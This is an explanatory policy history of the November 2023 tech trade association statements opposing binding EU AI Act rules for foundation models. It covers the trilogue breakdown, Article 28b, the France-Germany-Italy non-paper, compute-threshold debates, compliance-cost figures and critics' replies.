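# The tech trade associations' November 2023 statements against EU rules for foundation models

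## How foundation models came to block the AI Act negotiations, April 2021 to 19 November 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators agreed on its content in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. In the last weeks of the negotiation, the main dispute was over foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. On 23 and 27 November 2023, two groups of technology trade associations asked the negotiators to keep rules for these models to a minimum. By then, the Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting over the issue.

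### How an EU law is made

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each amend it. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the law passes only if both adopt the same text. Inside the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points and the countries' ambassadors handle the political ones. The country that holds the rotating presidency negotiates for all the governments. Spain held it in the second half of 2023.

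The Parliament and the Council usually agree on a common text in trilogues, closed meetings where small teams from both bargain with the Commission present. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, traces the practice to 1994 and counts 973 such meetings between 2019 and 2024. The negotiators work from a table with a column for each of the three institutions' positions and a fourth for the compromise. Staff handle much of the wording in technical meetings, and politicians settle what remains. A rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, leads the Parliament's team. The AI Act had two, Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania.

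Parliament and the Council must still formally approve the trilogue agreement, but any amendment would reopen the negotiations, so in practice the trilogue settles the text of the law. The Council presidency can offer only what enough governments will back, so a few large states can stall the negotiations by changing their positions late, as three did in November 2023.

### A law built around uses

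The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by the risk posed by their use. According to *European Union* (Library of Congress, 2021), it would ban certain harmful practices, set mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, and require only transparency, or nothing, of the rest. A program that ranks job applicants would face heavy obligations, while a spam filter built with the same technique would face none.

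Foundation models fit badly into this scheme because it regulates systems by their intended use, and these models have no specific one. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term for models that learn from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The Parliament later put a similar definition in its draft, quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy, which covers models "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a foundation model, and ChatGPT is a product that gives users an interface to it. Under the 2021 design, a firm that turned such a model into a hiring tool would have to meet all the high-risk duties, including those about training data it had never seen, while the company that trained the model might have no duties.

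The Council had noticed the gap before the public did. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) follows the drafts through three presidencies. Under Slovenia's text, the Act did not cover general-purpose AI as such, only its sale or use for a purpose the Act already regulated. The first real tightening came under the presidency of France, which later opposed binding rules for foundation models. The Council added certain duties for general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk settings. The Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk duties to these systems.

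After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the question drew attention beyond specialists. In March 2023 the two rapporteurs proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. The conservative member Axel Voss objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a critical report on industry lobbying. The rapporteurs dropped the idea and wrote separate duties for the models themselves.

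### Article 28b

The Parliament put those duties into a new Article 28b. Its committees backed the draft in May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL reported in *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a think tank that favoured binding rules, reprints the article in an appendix. It applied to every provider of a foundation model, whether the provider sold the model, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. Before release, the provider had to:

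- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, using methods such as the involvement of independent experts, and document the risks it could not remove;
- train only on datasets under proper governance, which included checking whether the sources were suitable and where they might be biased;
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and assess them through extensive testing and through evaluation with independent experts;
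- reduce the use of energy and resources, once European standards for this existed, and make the model's consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and usable instructions, so that downstream firms, those building on the model, could meet their own duties, and keep the documentation ready for the authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system, with some freedom to experiment in how it did so;
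- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) also had to disclose that AI was being used, build in safeguards against unlawful content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Nothing in the list depends on how the model is used. The Parliament had in effect added a second theory of risk to the Act. The Commission's fourth recital tied harm to AI's "specific application and use". The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) amended the recital to add "as well as the level of technological development".

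Providers had some grounds for worry. No technical standard yet defined an appropriate level of predictability, as The Future Society itself acknowledged. A Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that existing providers largely fell short of the Parliament's requirements, above all in what they disclosed about data, computing power and deployment. Digital rights campaigners, by contrast, complained that the text was too narrow. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said that it covered such systems only "to a limited extent", and much less broadly than the Parliament's earlier drafts.

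### The tiered approach

By mid-October 2023, the negotiators were discussing a tiered compromise, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. Agreement on it seemed close after the political trilogue of 24 October. The Parliament had already made a concession, since its Article 28b placed the same full set of duties on every foundation model. The heavier duties would have fallen mostly on companies from outside Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society that they would have applied to about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

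Spain put the plan into a draft on 5 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven, providers in the lower tier would document their models' performance and limits and prove that they had complied with copyright law. Providers in the upper tier would also register their models, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. A proposal on enforcement followed two days later. According to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate certain breaches, could demand access to a model, and would have "high-impact" models attacked by red teams, testers who act as adversaries.

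The line between the tiers was still undecided. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law taking effect, while the Parliament wanted them in the law itself. The large American companies also disagreed with one another. In a 13 October paper, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft asked for rules on only the most capable models. A few days later, Google urged the negotiators to reject the special tier, which it compared to inspecting how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car.

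### The breakdown of 9 and 10 November

On Thursday 9 November, representatives of several governments spoke against any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. The most influential were France, Germany and Italy. When the Parliament's team next met the Council's, it left about two hours early because there was nothing left to negotiate. Kohn and van Neerven treat the two meetings as one, held on 9 November, but the working party is a body of the Council alone, and Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, who was at the meeting the Parliament's team left, dated the walkout to the Friday. Zenner told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that on leaving he would have given the law a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he was back to even odds.

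The objecting governments had a legal argument and an economic one. Mangin reported in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that they thought the law should regulate AI systems according to risk, not the underlying models. Opponents of the tiers called them a "regulation within regulation". The economic argument was mainly about Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in spring 2023, had raised €105 million within weeks, and Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, had just secured a funding commitment of $500 million. Both were far behind OpenAI and Google in computing power, data and staff, and feared that new duties would make the gap permanent.

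Both companies also had unusual access to ministers. Mistral's chief lobbyist, Cédric O, was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. While in office, he said "we need more regulation", even if that meant diverging from the United States. In 2023 he wrote that the foundation model rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped start an open letter in which 150 companies opposed the draft. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard the top of the French state announce a decision based on it the next. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz, between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl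 obtained, the company asked the government to regulate applications rather than models.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concludes that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha was decisive. Its evidence that the firms had access to governments is strong, but its evidence that they changed the governments' positions is weaker. The Commission had started in 2021 from the idea that the law should regulate uses, and Microsoft had pressed the same point on it in March 2023, before Mistral existed, so German ministers did not need Aleph Alpha to suggest it. Lobbying better explains the timing, since IAPP reports that France and Germany openly gave the harm to firms like Mistral as their reason.

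Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the clearest argument from principle. In a statement that Willison (2023) preserves, he compared a foundation model to the programming language C. Governments ban malware written in C but not the language itself, he argued, and a model is likewise "an engine devoid of usage". Mistral's first model had exposed a weakness in this comparison a month earlier. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that the model would give detailed bomb-making instructions, which ChatGPT and its main rivals refused to provide. C contains no such instructions, and users could get them from the model without anyone building an application. Mensch answered that Mistral had left out filters deliberately, and that application developers should be responsible for safety, using tools that companies like Mistral ought to supply.

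### The non-paper

On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated a two-page non-paper (an informal position document), *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It welcomes the AI Act and restates its original premise that the "inherent risks" come from how people apply AI systems, not from the technology. The governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, the finished products, but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. For these models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", building on principles that the G7 countries were working out.

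The compulsory element of the governments' proposal was a model card, a short document on how a model works and what it can and cannot do. The governments gave examples of its content: the number of parameters, the intended use and limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. An AI governance body "could" write guidelines and check the cards. Companies would be able to report breaches to this body, which should make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could create penalties only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency requirements during an observation period, and only after an impact assessment.

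Compared with Article 28b, this proposal keeps some of the documentation requirements and drops nearly everything else. A developer would report the results of bias studies but would not have to govern its data, bring in independent experts or reduce the risks it found. The governments did want a published model card for every foundation model, and they left room for penalties.

They also declared themselves "opposed to a two-tier approach", even though the tiers would have put the heavier duties mainly on Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's American competitors. According to The Decoder, they worried that if a code bound only the large providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less and take their business elsewhere. That worry is coherent, but it is in some tension with the complaint that regulation itself would put the same small firms out of business.

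German ministers were pleased, and Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes the digital minister, Volker Wissing, as saying that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". An unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Benifei had sounded more flexible three days before the paper appeared. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that he thought leaving the matter to later implementing acts might unblock the talks, but did not want that outcome.

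The Commission proposed a compromise text on 19 November. The last trilogue of the year was due on 6 December, Spain's presidency ended at the end of that month, and European elections were coming in June 2024. Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline for a deal at about February 2024. The first trade association statement came out four days after the Commission's text.

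## What the trade associations asked for, and on what grounds, 23 and 27 November 2023

Experts from the member states were due to meet again on 23 November to seek a common position on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*. That day DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels federation of the digital industry, and 32 national associations published an appeal. Six other associations published theirs on 27 November. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council ended a technical meeting that day without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

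### The signatories and their earlier appeals

The first appeal, DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), has signatures from digital associations in all three countries behind the non-paper: Bitkom and ZVEI from Germany, Numeum and AFNUM from France, and Anitec-Assinform from Italy. Most of the other signatories are from elsewhere in the EU, but two are from Turkey and one is from Ukraine. The signatories called themselves European industry representatives, but DigitalEurope's members include non-European companies such as Apple and Google as well as Airbus, Ericsson and SAP, according to a Reuters report in The Hindu, *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models* (2023).

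Six associations, none of them among these 33 bodies, signed the second appeal, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). They were BSA, which represents software companies; CCIA, the computer and communications association whose European branch is CCIA Europe; ITI, for information technology companies; DOT Europe, for internet companies; eco, for the German internet industry; and the Developers Alliance, for software developers. They described their members as "European and International companies".

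Members of the two groups had already campaigned together. On 29 September, CCIA Europe led 15 associations in a call to regulate only high-risk applications of foundation models, such as those in healthcare or critical infrastructure. BVDW, a German signatory, published the text as *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). Five of the six November signatories took part, with only the Developers Alliance absent. Four associations that later joined DIGITALEUROPE's statement also took part, namely AFNUM, Anitec-Assinform, Infobalt of Lithuania and Digital Poland. The associations also asked that developers be free to forbid high-risk uses of their systems, or to limit their liability for what others did with them.

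Other parts of European business had made similar appeals. The signatories of the June 2023 open letter, *Künstliche Intelligenz* in its German version, included Mistral's three founders, the chief executive of Siemens, the chairman of Airbus and the president of MEDEF, the French employers' federation. They wanted the law to state only general principles, which a body of experts would apply. They also accepted that it was essential to examine transparency in development, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that MEDEF and its German counterpart, BDI, wrote to the negotiators on 17 November to oppose two-tier regulation.

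### The request

In the first statement, the associations backed efforts by some governments to "limit the scope for foundation models to transparency standards". They did not name the governments, but Reuters identified the efforts as the proposal by France, Germany and Italy. The associations thus accepted some rules for foundation models, but they did not define a transparency standard or say whether the law should make one binding.

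| | Non-paper, 18 November | First statement, 23 November | Second statement, 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties for foundation models** | A compulsory model card for each model, within codes of conduct | Transparency standards only | Possible duties, after consultation and in line with international work |
| **Separate tier for the most capable models** | Opposed | Opposed, because nobody can measure "very capable" | Concerned; criteria should follow risk, and any measurement the scientific consensus |
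| **Information for downstream firms** | Through the codes and model cards | Sharing and cooperation, with companies dividing responsibilities among themselves | A formal mechanism in the Act |
| **Enforcement** | Publication of suspected breaches; penalties possible later | No proposal | Co-regulation, without details |
| **Copyright** | No position | Existing law can deal with it | Existing law is comprehensive; new duties do not belong in the Act |

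The first statement, of 23 November, resembles the non-paper by Italy, France and Germany in its premise and in its opposition to a special category for the most capable models. But the three governments also wanted model cards to cover security as well as transparency, and wanted an authority to check them. The statement does not commit its signatories to either measure.

The second statement left more room for regulation. Its signatories did not endorse the three governments' position or ask negotiators to limit the rules to transparency. They objected mostly to unclear definitions, poor criteria and haste. They also wanted the law to ensure that model providers passed on information about capabilities and limitations, which the first group had left largely to companies.

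Industrial users of AI made the clearest call for foundation model providers to share information. On 24 November, the European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 chief executives and chairs of large European companies, sent the Commission a letter opposing stricter rules for foundation models. In the same letter, it asked that providers be "obliged to share" information on training data, data preparation, parameters and evaluation tests, which downstream firms need to meet their own duties.

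### Regulating uses instead of technology

All these appeals rest on the same argument. Bitkom and Numeum's *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotations* (2023), a joint letter from October, states it most plainly: "A risk only arises in a specific use case". The Act already covers dangerous uses, so if that is true, a duty on the model itself adds cost without adding safety and also applies to the model's many harmless uses.

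The research behind the Commission's proposal partly supports this. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) concluded that risks depend heavily on context and specific use, but also that safety risks can emerge as early as design and development, and that a failure in the initial data can produce errors for as long as a system is in use. If a foundation model's provider makes that mistake, hundreds of other companies may inherit it. They could test their own products for the resulting errors, but only the provider could correct the data.

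Google, a member of DIGITALEUROPE, had conceded more than this a month earlier. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a paper for the negotiators, it argued for regulating uses but also wrote that the Act should "remain open to certain non use-specific risks". It attributed these risks to "the a priori presence of harmful capabilities", meaning capabilities that are present before anyone has chosen a use. The Parliament's reason for writing Article 28b was similar.

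The request for information sharing also weakens the strict argument that the law should regulate only how models are used. A provider that must disclose its training data and test results has that duty because it supplies a model, whatever its customers do with it. The associations' real position was therefore that duties on models should be few and should serve the firms downstream. That position is reasonable, but the principle of regulating only uses does not support it.

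Bitkom and Numeum wanted companies to be free to allocate responsibilities by contract, and DIGITALEUROPE's group asked for something similar. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, objected that model providers often have the stronger bargaining position and can shape those contracts. A start-up that rents access to a large American model is unlikely to negotiate its terms, including what the provider hands over, so on this point freedom of contract would probably favour the large provider over the small European firm.

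### Start-ups and the figures behind the argument

In the first statement, the associations argued on economic grounds that promising foundation model companies were emerging in Europe, and that the Act might "regulate them out of existence" or force them to leave. In support, they said that only 8% of European companies used AI, that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns came from the EU, and that a firm with 50 employees could face compliance costs of "well over €300,000" for a single product.

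The 8% figure was accurate. A footnote attributes it to the Commission's digital indicators for 2023, and it matches surveys of firms with ten or more employees by Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. According to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), 7.7% of these firms used AI in 2021 and 8.1% in 2023. The share rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, the newest Eurostat figure. In October 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported that 42% of small and mid-sized firms in a Eurobarometer survey used AI or "algorithmic management". Algorithmic management includes scheduling and monitoring software that may contain no AI, so this figure is not comparable with Eurostat's.

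AI adoption more than doubled in the two years in which the AI Act became law. Firms might have adopted AI faster without the Act, so the increase does not show that it was harmless. But the low 2023 figure was not evidence about the Act either, because the Act was not yet law. The figure also covered companies that use AI, while the disputed duties would have fallen on the few that train foundation models.

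The 3% figure is harder to check because the associations gave no date or count. Their footnote cites the research firm CB Insights' online list of unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion), which changes as companies grow, fail or go public. Even if the share was right, it shows only that Europe was behind, not why.

The €300,000 comes from a study by Renda and colleagues, which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the Commission. The associations called it "the Commission's own data", although according to the study's legal notice it reflects only the views of its authors. The study's estimate started from interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. He described a firm with 100 employees that launches one medical device and has no quality management system, meaning documented procedures for controlling its work. Setting up such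 a system and getting the device through assessment would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, and keeping it compliant would cost another €71,400 a year.

To adapt this to smaller firms, the researchers assumed that some costs are fixed and that the rest grow with the number of staff:

*total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)*

In the cheapest case, the fixed part is about €167,000 and the variable part about €97,000. A firm with 50 employees pays all of the fixed part and half of the variable part, or roughly €216,000 in the first year. The most expensive case comes to €319,000, so "well over €300,000" somewhat overstates even the top of the range. For a firm of the same size that already has a quality management system, the study estimates €159,000 to €202,000.

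In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from CEPS, another think tank, replied that a company would bear the full amount only if it had no quality management system, and that only providers of high-risk systems needed one. The Commission expected high-risk systems to be 5% to 15% of all AI systems. The figure DIGITALEUROPE's group used in 2023 needed the same caveats, but the group applied it to "one single AI-enabled product" and did not mention high risk.

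People disagreed about how many firms would have to set up a quality management system from scratch. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said the official impact assessment left out the cost of these systems because most companies making AI already had one, and counting it would be "misleading". But the study probably underestimated some other costs. Most of the experts at its workshop thought €32 an hour did not reflect what AI specialists earn, and the study did not count legal fees or the cost of a delayed launch. €300,000 may not have been an exaggeration for a small software firm that had no quality management system.

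But the figure is of little use for judging rules for foundation models. The researchers finished their work in April 2021, two years before the Parliament drafted Article 28b, and they estimated the compliance costs of a firm selling a high-risk product. Exempting the company that trained the underlying model would not lower the seller's costs, and could raise them if the seller then had to investigate the model itself. Article 28b did require model providers to run a quality management system, so part of the estimate might apply to them, but the costs of a medical device maker with 100 employees are a poor guide to those of a company that trains large models.

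### Can anyone measure a "very capable" model?

The tiered approach needed a test for which models belonged in the upper tier. DIGITALEUROPE's group wrote that "very capable" and "high-impact" are concepts that "cannot be measured". The 27 November group made the weaker and more defensible claim that the proposed criteria had no clear link to risk.

The leading candidate was compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. The most detailed European case against it came in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that the European AI Forum, a federation of AI companies, issued on 24 October with the start-ups Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. They argued that the number of operations has no bearing on a model's risk and does not correlate with its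 capabilities, that legislators would have to update any threshold constantly, and that developers could easily get around it. The statement expressed the threshold in FLOPS, or operations per second, which measure a machine's speed, but its objections apply equally to the total number of operations used in training.

Google's paper has a better version of the argument. It says a compute threshold would treat two models trained with the same amount of compute alike, even if only one of the developers had checked its data for bias and tested its model for safety. Google added that developers were learning to get the same performance from fewer operations, and gave Mistral's first model as an example of a small model that performed surprisingly well. It thought counting users, another proposal, was no better, because nobody knows the number until after release, and a system with few users can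 do great harm if they make decisions in critical sectors. Google preferred to evaluate what models produce, and wanted the Commission to work out the methods with industry and other experts in a code of practice for the most advanced models.

These objections show that compute is a poor measure of safety, but the upper tier was meant to select models for closer examination, so its criterion only had to be roughly right. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, because it has to buy or rent the machines, and an authority can check the estimate against records. Google acknowledged that greater scale went with greater capability "as of now", if the design, training method and data stayed the same, and that benchmarks for its preferred evaluations were "not commonly established". Evaluations also require a finished model, whereas a company can use a compute threshold to work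 out in advance which rules to prepare for.

The claim that nobody can measure capability was therefore too strong, at least as an argument against having any tiers. The first statement's other objection, "not future proof", was sounder. Any fixed threshold will gradually cover ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and it will miss small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Legislators can reduce these problems, but not eliminate them, by letting an authority change the threshold and add other criteria.

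The European AI Forum proposed tiers based on how open a model is. Every provider would have to document its model, data, risks, training process and environmental impact, test the model internally with red teams, and cooperate with the authorities. A provider that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Closed models would also need testing by vetted outsiders before release, a system for reducing risks, and independent audits after release.

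This goes well beyond what the trade associations requested a month later, and Aleph Alpha signed it while asking the German government to regulate applications instead of models. It would also reward the disclosure that downstream firms wanted. But openness indicates danger no better than compute does. A highly capable open model would be exempt from outside testing, even though its developer could not withdraw copies people had already downloaded.

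### Copyright and sector laws

In both statements, the associations opposed new copyright duties, arguing that the EU already has suitable rules. Article 4 of the Copyright Directive allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder opts out. The associations held that this already balances the interests of developers and authors.

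The article settles only part of the problem, because it lets an author opt out but does not require a developer to disclose what it used. The author therefore has no easy way to find out whether the developer complied. The summary of copyrighted training material in Article 28b would have helped with this. It was also a transparency duty, the one type of rule that DIGITALEUROPE's group said it could support, and the group did not explain why this one should be an exception. The six associations of 27 November had a stronger objection, which concerned procedure. They pointed out that the copyright provisions were added late, without an impact assessment or a consultation. Bitkom and Numeum had added that copyright does not belong in a law on product safety.

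The first statement's remaining complaint was that the Act overlapped with existing laws for particular sectors, especially the Medical Devices Regulation. "We are simply collateral damage," a spokesperson for the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers told Reuters. The laws did overlap. Renda and colleagues assumed that 70% of AI products would already need a conformity assessment under other EU laws, and they added the cost of the AI assessment to that. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the €300,000 figure, since the study also notes that most established medical device companies already have a quality management system. The complaint also doesn't concern foundation models. The double assessment came from the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so limiting the duties on models to transparency would have left it in place.

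## Replies from critics, small firms and AI start-ups, 24 November to 6 December 2023

Few critics answered the trade associations by name. Most letters and articles published before the trilogue of 6 December addressed the governments of France, Germany and Italy, or criticised the technology industry's lobbying as a whole. Stanford CRFM, however, listed foundation model developers in DIGITALEUROPE among the opponents of a two-tier system. The criticism still applies to at least the 33 associations that had backed the three governments.

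### Self-regulation and its enforcement

On 26 November the AI4People Institute, a Brussels organisation concerned with the ethics of AI, sent an open letter, *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), to President Macron, Prime Minister Meloni and Chancellor Scholz. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the other signatories called codes of conduct insufficient "even when mandatory". They argued that companies that regulate themselves may put profit before safety, that nobody had explained who would monitor the codes, and that a company that spent little on its code would gain an advantage over one that took the task seriously. One co-signatory, Patrice Chazerand, had been director of public affairs at DIGITALEUROPE but by then did the same job for the institute, so the signature is not evidence of a split inside the trade association.

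The next day, *Le Monde* published *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), by Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe and eleven other AI specialists. They wrote that even the designers of foundation models do not understand exactly how the models work. They expected a voluntary code to have very uncertain results, and described the duties the Parliament proposed as common-sense rules that most advanced industries already follow. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act without foundation models would be "a historic failure". According to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had promoted for years to escape binding rules. Germany's data protection authorities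 also opposed self-regulation, Table.Media reported on 30 November.

The governments had a partial answer, since their plan allowed for checks on the model cards and for later penalties. Jascha Bareis therefore overstated the plan's weaknesses in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, by writing that it had no external check and no way to impose sanctions.

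But any penalty would have taken a long time to introduce. The governments of Italy, France and Germany did not state how long the observation period would last. The EU would probably have needed another law afterwards, and the AI Act had already taken more than two and a half years. Only breaches of the transparency requirements would have been punishable, so a developer that published an honest model card for a dangerous model would not have been penalised.

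AI4People's other objections were weaker. The signatories predicted a patchwork of codes, one for each company or sector, although the governments wanted the codes to follow common G7 principles. The signatories also asked the EU to approve the Act "in its original form", presumably meaning the draft as it stood before the three governments intervened. But the Commission's original text had no rules for foundation models, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out, and the trade associations wanted to return to its scope.

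### Who would carry the burden

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argued that if developers had no duties, small firms might have to fix flaws that were there from the start, which some could not do. Bengio and colleagues raised the same concern about large manufacturers. They wrote that European aerospace, car and energy companies, which owe their success to reliable critical functions, might bear sole responsibility for unreliable models.

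Among business groups, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, pressed this objection hardest. In an earlier paper, *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, it explained that such firms lack the money and technical resources to train advanced models and so rent access from a handful of providers. Just before the December trilogue, it published its own plan, *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, which would leave start-ups and medium-sized developers largely free of regulation. Dominant providers would have to pass a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that a product meets the legal requirements. The alliance wanted to identify these providers using three thresholds, modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act for large online platforms: computing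 power, number of end users and number of business users.

For the largest companies this was stricter than Article 28b, which required the involvement of independent experts but no outside certificate.

DIGITALEUROPE's group also claimed to speak for small firms. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), the group's statement of 23 November, asked negotiators to "let SMEs apply GPAI". Like DIGITALEUROPE, the alliance feared a broad definition of high risk, and it cited researchers who thought the definition could cover up to 58% of AI systems, against the Commission's figure of 5% to 15%. The two organisations disagreed about the companies that supply the models. The alliance is a better guide to what small customers want, since DIGITALEUROPE's members include Google, which would have had to bear the new duties. But the alliance also had its own interest in the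 outcome, because its plan put the duties on its members' suppliers and spared any members that trained models themselves.

Not all small firms agreed with it. Bathke (2023), in *What does the EU's AI Act mean for Europe's SMEs?*, interviewed Martin Ragan, co-founder of Cequence.io, a Slovak start-up whose chatbot searches contracts. Ragan leaned towards the three governments' position. He said that while a European firm waited for regulators to approve a new model, an American one could copy the idea and "blow you out of the water". However, Article 28b did not require a regulator's approval before release, and an American company selling in the EU would have had the same duties.

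The German AI Association had more than 400 members, including both model developers and their customers. Its statement of 30 November agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on uses, and rejected tiers based on computing power (German AI Association, 2023). But it also supported a clearly defined list of minimum duties for model developers. It argued that a firm using a poorly documented model in a high-risk product cannot judge its legal risk. The firm may then give up on the product, or buy from a provider rich enough to promise to cover its customers' legal losses. Small European developers cannot make that promise, so they could lose customers if the law did not require documentation.

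This is the best argument in the debate for why European model developers might want some rules for themselves. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, took a similar middle position. It did not want to free developers of all responsibility, and thought the G7 code should not replace important transparency requirements.

The camps were close on disclosure. The Verfassungsblog post exaggerated by claiming that the governments' proposal would shift "all" compliance and liability costs to users of the models, because sellers of high-risk products had duties under every draft. But disclosure cannot remove a flaw. A firm that learns from a model card that its supplier's model is biased still has to work around the bias or find another supplier.

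The public seems to have sided with the downstream firms. Davies reported a YouGov poll for the campaign group Control AI in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*. More than 80% of 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted the creators of AI models to be liable for damage, rather than the small businesses that distribute or use them, though few people would choose to hold small businesses liable when offered that contrast.

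Bengio and colleagues also argued that compliance would act as a label of trust and help European developers sell their models at home and abroad. The three governments had used the same premise to oppose a code that covered only large providers. If the premise is right, it favours duties for every provider and counts against the DIGITAL SME Alliance's plan, which would have left most European developers without the label.

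### What compliance would cost

The Future Society estimated what it would cost a provider, beyond its existing practices, to comply with Article 28b, the strictest version of the rules under negotiation. The estimates covered models of several sizes, the smallest trained with 10^24 FLOP.

The estimate has three parts. Internal evaluation would require five extra people for three months and cost €362,500 at San Francisco salaries (three people at €200,000 a year and two at about €425,000). External evaluation would cost €101,162. This covers ten days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, a month of the provider's own staff to support them and €30,000 in other fees, plus 10% because one model in ten would fail and need a second evaluation. Technical documentation and a quality management system would cost another €360,000.

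| | 10^24 FLOP model | GPT-4 | 10^26 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal evaluation** | €362,500 | €507,500 | €644,000 |
| **External evaluation** | €101,000 | €161,000 | €410,000 |
| **Documentation and quality management** | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total compliance cost** | €824,000 | €1.03 million | €1.41 million |
| **Investment in the model** | €60.7 million | €457 million | €1.99 billion |
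| **Compliance share** | 1.34% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The 1.34% includes the compliance cost in the total investment. As a share of the €60.7 million alone, €824,000 is 1.36%.

In the same memo, The Future Society recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were discussing, so its assumptions need checking. Some overstate the cost, such as the use of San Francisco salaries, which by its own account are two to three times European ones. Others make the percentage look smaller. About €41.4 million of the €60.7 million investment is a year's wages, which The Future Society took from half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll and applied to models of every size. Mistral had only 18 employees in late 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Without wages, the investment would fall to €19.3 million and the compliance share would rise to 4.3%.

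The Future Society also counted the full price of the chips as a cost of a single model, although a developer can reuse them for the next one. It did not estimate the cost of checking training data or summarising copyrighted works. €330,000 of its documentation cost comes from the medical device estimate that the trade associations used, and has the same weakness.

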